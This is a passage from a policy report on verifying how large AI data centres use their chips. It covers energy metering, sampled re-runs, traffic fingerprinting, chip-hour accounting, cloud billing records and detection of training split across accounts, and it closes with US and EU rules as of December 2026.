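The energy reading does not rule out this much computing, but nobody has shown that an operator could hide a training run of this size there. The calculation also applies a fraction measured on single A100s to a building full of H100s. Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole site, partly because an operator can choose how to spread the declared work over its chips. They read the energy from a counter inside the chip, whereas an external meter would include power conversion and cooling, which would add uncertainty.

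Even as a rough guide, the result is discouraging for very large sites. Under the strictest conditions, the meter would leave room for a training run three times California's limit of 10^26 operations. With only the number format confirmed, it would leave room for 6.4 × 10^27 operations, more than the largest training run expected in late 2026. The result is better for a 100 MW site, where the strictest conditions would leave room for about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and reaching 10^26 would take nine months.

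Counting chips would help, because chips run well below their peak speed in training, so a run needs more of them. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 100,000 H100s, or roughly one in seven at the gigawatt site. An energy total might not reveal that run, but the operator would still have to account for those chips.

### Re-running a sample of the declared work

A verifier can't take the operator's list of declared work on trust, because false entries could cover the hours that a hidden run used. Baker and colleagues propose re-running a random sample. For a chatbot, it would work like this:

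1. The operator keeps each request and answer, with the model version and settings.
2. The verifier picks some of them at random.
3. The operator loads those requests and the model onto a computer that both sides trust.
4. The computer runs them again and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

To check a simulation, a computer reruns it from one saved state and confirms that it reaches the next. Declared training is checked the same way, using saved versions of the weights.

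If a share f of the declared computing never took place, the probability that n samples include at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 95% chance of catching the operator, the verifier needs 14 samples if 20% of the declared computing is false, 59 if 5% is false and 299 if 1% is false. These numbers don't depend on the size of the site. But the verifier must choose samples in proportion to the computing they represent. If it picked log entries with equal probability, it could easily miss one huge false job among millions of short chats.

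Re-running the declared jobs shows that they are genuine, but can't reveal jobs the operator left out. The operator may also have overstated how much computing a genuine job needed. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and checking intermediate results as well as final answers. They expect unnecessary calculations in the operator's code to be the hardest kind of exaggeration to detect.

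Re-running a thousandth of the work at a 100 MW site takes only about 100 kW, or nine H100 servers. A more practical obstacle is that language models often give different answers to the same request, because they choose words partly at random and because small rounding differences depend on which other requests the chip is processing. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that fairly simple measures, such as recording the random numbers and re-running whole batches, could make serving exactly repeatable. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software designed to make its own large model repeatable with little loss of speed. Methods for checking training are less mature, and researchers have tested them in only a few experiments.

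Confidentiality is a bigger problem. The requests may contain medical records or company secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to store their requests at all. Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk:

- Large customers could store their own data and produce it when asked.
- The operator could delete records after a few days if the verifier has found no discrepancies.
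- Small customers could be exempt, as long as the verifier checks that some of them really are small.
- The operator could keep only a random sample, which the verifier chooses without seeing the contents.

The last option needs a way to refer to data without revealing it, and fingerprints provide one.

### Fingerprinting the site's traffic

An operator that writes its records after the event could make them fit whatever the meters showed. To prevent this, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taking a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves the site. These fingerprints work like those in Shavit's plan, but cover data traffic instead of a model's weights. The procedure has five steps:

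1. A device on every data connection to the outside computes a fingerprint for each group of data packets.
2. The device sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. A glass splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks a fingerprint at random, and the operator has to produce the data behind it.
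5. A secure computer re-runs the requests, rebuilds the outgoing data and checks that it gives the same fingerprint.

Monitoring a site's network connection and re-running its answers wouldn't stop an operator from training a model in secret, but it would make the model harder to use. The operator would have to get the weights out through the monitored connection or serve the new model from the same site, where re-runs would show that its answers didn't come from the declared model. Some information could still leave inside ordinary-looking answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a whole model could get out within days if re-runs match only approximately. Exact re-runs would prevent most of this leakage. Someone would also have to guard the building, or the operator could carry the weights out on a drive.

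Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 H100-generation GPUs would send out 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate leaves out the servers that hold the drives, but it also assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte message. Packing several tokens into each message and compressing the data would greatly reduce the volume.

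Fingerprints protect the operator's secrets only if each one covers enough text. Otherwise, a verifier could compute the fingerprints of all likely short messages and look for matches. According to Cankaya and colleagues, covering at least ten tokens at a time or combining about a hundred packets should prevent this.

In April 2026 the device was still a design. Banks and armed forces already use equipment that does parts of the job, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how the re-runs could take place without confidential data leaving the operator's building. A sealed room would hold three small groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result could leave the room only if all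 three groups agreed on it. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

It is also unclear how much of a real site's traffic an operator could explain. Besides users' requests, the site's connections carry file transfers, engineers' remote logins and messages between management programs. Some of these will be hard to reproduce exactly. A mismatch could result from a fault rather than a violation, so Cankaya argues that both sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

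### Accounting for every chip-hour

Re-runs and fingerprints help to establish what the declared work was. The verifier still has to check whether it was enough to keep the site's chips busy. Baker and colleagues describe a method that compares two totals:

1. Count the chips and record how many hours each was active, for instance with an electricity meter on each server's power supply.
2. Add up the operations in the declared jobs, after checking a sample of them.
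3. Convert the operations into chip-hours, assuming that the operator ran the jobs efficiently.
4. Subtract this from the recorded chip-hours and ask the operator to explain the rest.

Over 90 days, 71,000 H100s that are always active provide 153 million chip-hours. Suppose the declared jobs add up to 2 × 10^26 operations. One H100 could do 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at its peak, so the result depends on the assumed utilisation:

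at 40%: 2 × 10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) ≈ 139 million chip-hours, leaving 14 million unexplained

at 50%: 2 × 10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 111 million chip-hours, leaving 42 million unexplained

A small change in assumed efficiency triples the unexplained time, from 14 million hours to 42 million. A hidden run that used all 42 million hours could reach about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the operator is honest and ran its jobs at 40%, inefficiency accounts for 28 million of those hours. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They suggest basing the assumption on what similar sites achieve, and helping honest operators become more efficient. Timing the re-runs on the same model of chip should narrow the range further, because it shows how fast the declared work can run.

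Power readings are much more useful here than for counting operations, because idle servers draw much less power than busy ones. Cankaya also describes a check for chips supposed to be unused. The verifier fills their memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A chip that has to keep all that data has no room for a model. Filling a group of servers takes tens of minutes, or hours if they contain disks. Engineers have only begun to test the idea.

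Chip-hours are the easiest of these quantities to measure because the industry already bills by them. Estimating the right efficiency was still a research problem when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. Meter precision also affects the cost. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, but measuring each chip separately could mean redesigning servers and installing millions of devices. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend external sensors mainly where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing wouldn't matter.

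The accounts are sensitive because a full list of jobs would show a competitor what the operator is working on and how well its software runs. The detailed comparison should therefore also take place on a computer that both sides trust. Work other than AI needs its own checks. A render farm can let the verifier re-run frames, but Baker and colleagues suggest moving some other kinds of work to ordinary processors so that it no longer complicates the count.

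Rental sites are the hardest case, because the operator can account for every rented hour without showing that any of them went to permitted work. The tenants would have to provide the job lists, the data and the code for re-runs. If one large tenant refused, its share of the site would remain unexplained even if all the others cooperated.

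## What customer and billing records would contradict

The company that rents chips to a tenant (the provider) keeps billing and maintenance records, which could be useful to a verifier even if the tenant won't let its work be re-run. These records rarely show what a job computed, but they can contradict what a tenant or an operator says about it.

### What a provider already holds

Heim and colleagues used interviews and published privacy policies to work out what providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it. Customers can fake much of the information about who they are, such as names, billing addresses and IP addresses. It would be much harder to alter the record of which chips they rented and for how long. Providers also measure their clusters' power use and the traffic between servers, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer can change these readings only by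 running its work differently, which would probably slow that work down. Providers normally can't see a customer's code or data.

The table shows the pattern to expect from each use. The rental column describes a site with many unrelated tenants, because rental isn't a kind of computation.

| Record | Rental to many tenants | Film rendering | Serving | One large training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
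| Identity and payment | Unrelated companies spending their own money | Studios and their suppliers | A company with users or business customers | One AI developer with a very large bill |
| Chips and rental period | Orders of many sizes, starting and ending at different times | More machines before a deadline | Chips added as users arrive, or a block reserved for years | Thousands of identical chips for weeks or months |
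| Traffic between servers | Only among each tenant's own servers | Very little, except to storage | Heavy within small groups | Heavy among all the servers |
| Data in and out | Mixed | Scene files in, finished frames out | Many small requests at all hours | A large delivery at the start, then little |
| Energy | Fairly steady, well below the maximum | Higher before deadlines | Often lower at night | High and steady |
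| How busy the chips are | Uneven | Busy, but mostly not with the matrix arithmetic that AI uses | Varies with the number of requests | Steadily busy, apart from faults |

The order for chips is the earliest evidence, because the provider has it before any work starts. Heim and colleagues give 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation as an example of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. That is more than necessary, because at 34% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those chips would do about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and 38,000 would be enough. A customer willing to wait nine months would need only about 12,400. A provider that watched for orders of 60,000 chips would therefore miss many runs above the limit.

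Network records can also clear a tenant suspected of large-scale training. The provider knows which of its servers can communicate and how fast. If only a slow connection links two groups of servers, the groups can't have shared an ordinary training run efficiently, however many chips the tenant rented.

Software can classify some of these readings. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95% accuracy, on a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. But recognising a model's design is a different task from distinguishing training from serving. Researchers also ran most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a small range of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

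Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, a customer who wants a cluster large enough for frontier training would first have to prove its identity and say what the cluster is for. The provider would then compare the readings with that statement and investigate unclear cases. For customers this large, the identity check could be as thorough as the ones banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on who really owns the company.

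### Two tenants with the same bill

Suppose that two tenants each use 69 million H100-hours in 90 days. At $2 an hour, each pays $138 million. The first holds 32,000 linked chips the whole time. The second rents groups of 64 chips, and the number of groups varies between 300 at night and 700 at the afternoon peak, with an average of 500:

first tenant: 32,000 chips × 2,160 hours ≈ 69 million chip-hours

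second tenant: 500 groups × 64 chips × 2,160 hours ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The totals can't separate them. At 40% utilisation, either tenant could have done 10^26 FLOP.

A better figure to look at is the smallest number of chips each tenant ever held. Training runs normally keep the same chips day and night, and the second tenant kept only 300 groups, or 19,200 chips, throughout. The most that those chips could have done is:

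19,200 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run could in principle expand every afternoon, but only if fast links connected all 700 groups, and the provider knows whether they do. If there are no fast links between the groups, the second tenant can't have carried out a large ordinary training run, though it could still have generated practice attempts for someone else's reinforcement learning.

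The total amount of data transferred is poor evidence of whether a tenant is training a model or serving a chatbot, because the two totals are too close. A tenant that trains on 36 trillion tokens of text brings in about 144 terabytes, and one that serves short chatbot answers sends out about 5 terabytes a day, or 450 terabytes in 90 days. The timing of the traffic is much more informative, because the training text can arrive within days from a few addresses, while the chatbot handles about 3 billion requests every day.

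Real tenants are often harder to tell apart, because large AI companies tend to reserve whole clusters in advance, as most of CoreWeave's customers do. A chatbot company with a three-year contract pays for the same number of chips at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., so its bill looks like the first tenant's. The provider then has to check what the chips were doing. If most of them sit idle at night, the tenant is probably serving a chatbot. If all 32,000 stay busy for three months and constantly exchange data with one another, while hardly any requests arrive from outside, they are very unlikely to be serving a chatbot.

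### Training split across accounts

A tenant could spread a training run over several accounts or providers, so that no single bill looks large. Banks have a similar problem with customers who break up a large payment to avoid a report, which is called structuring. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect the AI version. They make five assumptions:

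- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers record the chips, time, links and data traffic of each job.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

In the first of two detection stages, the provider compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between servers. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as possible training. If the legal limit is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10^24 to also catch pieces of a larger run. An H100 customer would reach that threshold after spending about $1.4 million.

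The second stage adds up each customer's possible training jobs, including those at other providers. Jobs that follow one another count together. Jobs that run at the same time count together if they exchange more than a set amount of data. The customer is due for an inspection if the total reaches the legal limit, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model in about three years. For a limit of 10^26, that speed is:

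10^26 ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

About 2,600 H100s can do this at 40% utilisation. The speed test makes splitting work between providers much less useful. A customer that wants to finish in nine months has to work at four times the threshold speed, so the scheme would flag it even if the reporting providers hosted only slightly more than a quarter of the work.

But the scheme would also flag every honest customer with more than about 2,600 H100s, which draw only 3.7 MW. Seferis and Fist accept this because they prefer unnecessary inspections to missed runs and expect few companies to be large enough to be flagged. The second reason is weaker now. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chips running at the end of 2025 could supply about 6,000 customers of that size. The real number must be far lower, because a few companies use a large share of the chips, but there could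 still be many inspections. A limit of 5 × 10^27, close to the largest runs expected in late 2026, would raise the speed threshold to about 132,000 H100s and leave very few customers to inspect.

The assumption of fewer than ten providers no longer holds for a run of 10^26 FLOP. In 2024 Heim and colleagues listed nine of the largest computing companies. Apple and Meta mainly use their chips themselves, which leaves Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. CoreWeave, SpaceXAI, Huawei and Megaspeed have each installed or bought enough chips to draw well over 100 MW, which brings the count to eleven. The full count must be higher, since 10 MW of B300s can finish such a run in about nine months and many smaller neoclouds could have that much. The assumption is more plausible for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP at a single provider, because that run would need roughly 480 MW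 for nine months.

Seferis and Fist say the number of providers doesn't matter. That is true if they all report to one central body, since adding up fifty reports is not much harder than adding up ten. The bigger problem is getting every provider to take part. A single large provider outside the scheme could host a whole run, and some of the eleven are in countries that are unlikely to share customer records with one another. Seferis and Fist also see politics and legislation as the main obstacle.

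They also name three trends that could defeat the scheme or make it less useful:

- **More efficient training.** They cite estimates that a given level of ability takes about a third as much computing each year. A limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 10^25 within two years to keep catching equally capable models, and each reduction would bring in more honest customers.
- **Training in nearly independent parts.** If the parts of a run hardly had to communicate, nothing would show that they belonged together. In experiments on small models, researchers have already cut communication about 500-fold. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would still be noticeable in a frontier run, because it would be large and regular.
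- **Powerful models that anyone can download.** Removing such a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so no threshold designed for large training runs would catch it.

Reinforcement learning makes the second problem more urgent. Cursor's updates to its distant clusters were only a few gigabytes each, so a data threshold designed for ordinary training could easily be too high to identify such clusters as part of the run. Seferis and Fist support their scheme by reasoning through the possible cases, so it would be useful to test it next on a real provider's records, including some from reinforcement learning.

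### When the provider and the tenant are allied

A provider can alter its billing records more easily than a customer can. Heim and colleagues warn that providers have an unusually strong incentive to file false reports when they are the same company as the developer or a close partner, because both profit from faster AI progress. Such ties are common. Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI has had close financial ties with Microsoft, as Anthropic has with Amazon. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny and a confidential way for staff to report violations. They suggest that providers could eventually need a licence and lose it for false reporting.

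Supporters of checking records can reply that an operator faking a business also has to fool people outside the company. Banks have their own record of each payment. The chip maker knows what it sold, and the telecoms company that connects the site can measure how much data passes through. Customers can say whether they rented the chips.

Contacting customers is a good check when the operator claims to have many of them. A 100 MW site should take in about $900 million a year, so an operator faking its business would have to invent a lot of revenue. If a fifth of the revenue came from fake customers, the verifier would need to contact only 14 customers for a 95% chance of finding a fake, by the same arithmetic as for re-running jobs. It would have to choose them at random in proportion to their bills and find their contact details itself, because the operator could supply a false telephone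 number along with a false invoice.

The reply is much weaker when the operator has one large tenant that is also its ally. The bank will confirm the payment because the payment is real, and the tenant will confirm the contract. The verifier then has to find someone with no stake in the arrangement. If the tenant says it serves a chatbot, the chatbot's users or the businesses that pay for it could fill that role. If the tenant says it uses the chips for private research, there may be no such person, in which case the verifier will have to examine the work itself.

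### The law in December 2026

American law requires few of these records, and most of the recent rules are meant to keep advanced chips out of China rather than to find large training runs.

An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so a 100 MW site full of H100s would have been exempt. The order also required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. To carry this out, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. The department hadn't adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues had already pointed out that the rule would leave out American customers, whose training runs could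 be just as risky.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department published guidance on warning signs that someone may be diverting AI chips. One is a data centre that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is buying. A verifier would make the same comparison. The guidance doesn't oblige companies to keep records, but a company that ignores a warning sign will find it harder to argue later that it didn't know.

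In January 2026, the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), introduced customer checks another way, through export licensing. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of some chip exports to China that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient checks its own customers, using "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

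Until November 2026, American export rules let a Chinese company rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy. BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that the rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes this loophole, and McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, connects it to the suspicions about Megaspeed. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports.

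Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

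one H100: 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That many H100s draw about 1 MW and would need more than ten years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

The BIS rule could still help a verifier, because providers will need better records of who owns their customers. They have to identify the ultimate parent of the company that signed the contract, and a verifier could use that information to discover that a tenant and an operator belong to the same group. Providers have to keep checking after the chips arrive, because a new customer can turn a permitted use into one that needs a licence, and they have to count linked data centres as one. Data centres that already served customers who trigger the licence requirement have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The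 terms could change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that a foreign adversary is misusing their services. That could help an honest provider with a suspicious tenant, but a provider colluding with the tenant would not report it. None of these measures would require a provider to report a training run by an American customer, however large.

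### Electricity reports by type of work

Verifiers could eventually also compare an operator's claim with reports of its electricity use. Maksimov wants Congress to make data centres report the electricity they use for training and for serving separately. As of spring 2026, the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, had only a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The agency's head told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that the results would help shape a compulsory national survey, but no law or regulation required one.

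The European Union already requires reports from data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, enough for about 360 H100s. According to Heim and colleagues, the reports cover installed power, energy consumption and the amount of data that enters and leaves. A verifier could use them to check an operator's general description of a site, but they don't separate training from serving.

Requiring operators to report how their electricity use splits between training and serving would be useful mainly because it would put their claims on record. An operator that had told the energy agency that half its electricity went to training could hardly tell a verifier that the site only served a chatbot. The verifier would need each site's own report, however, and Maksimov suggests that the agency could combine and anonymise the figures before publishing them. The law would also have to say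 whether generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning counts as training or serving.
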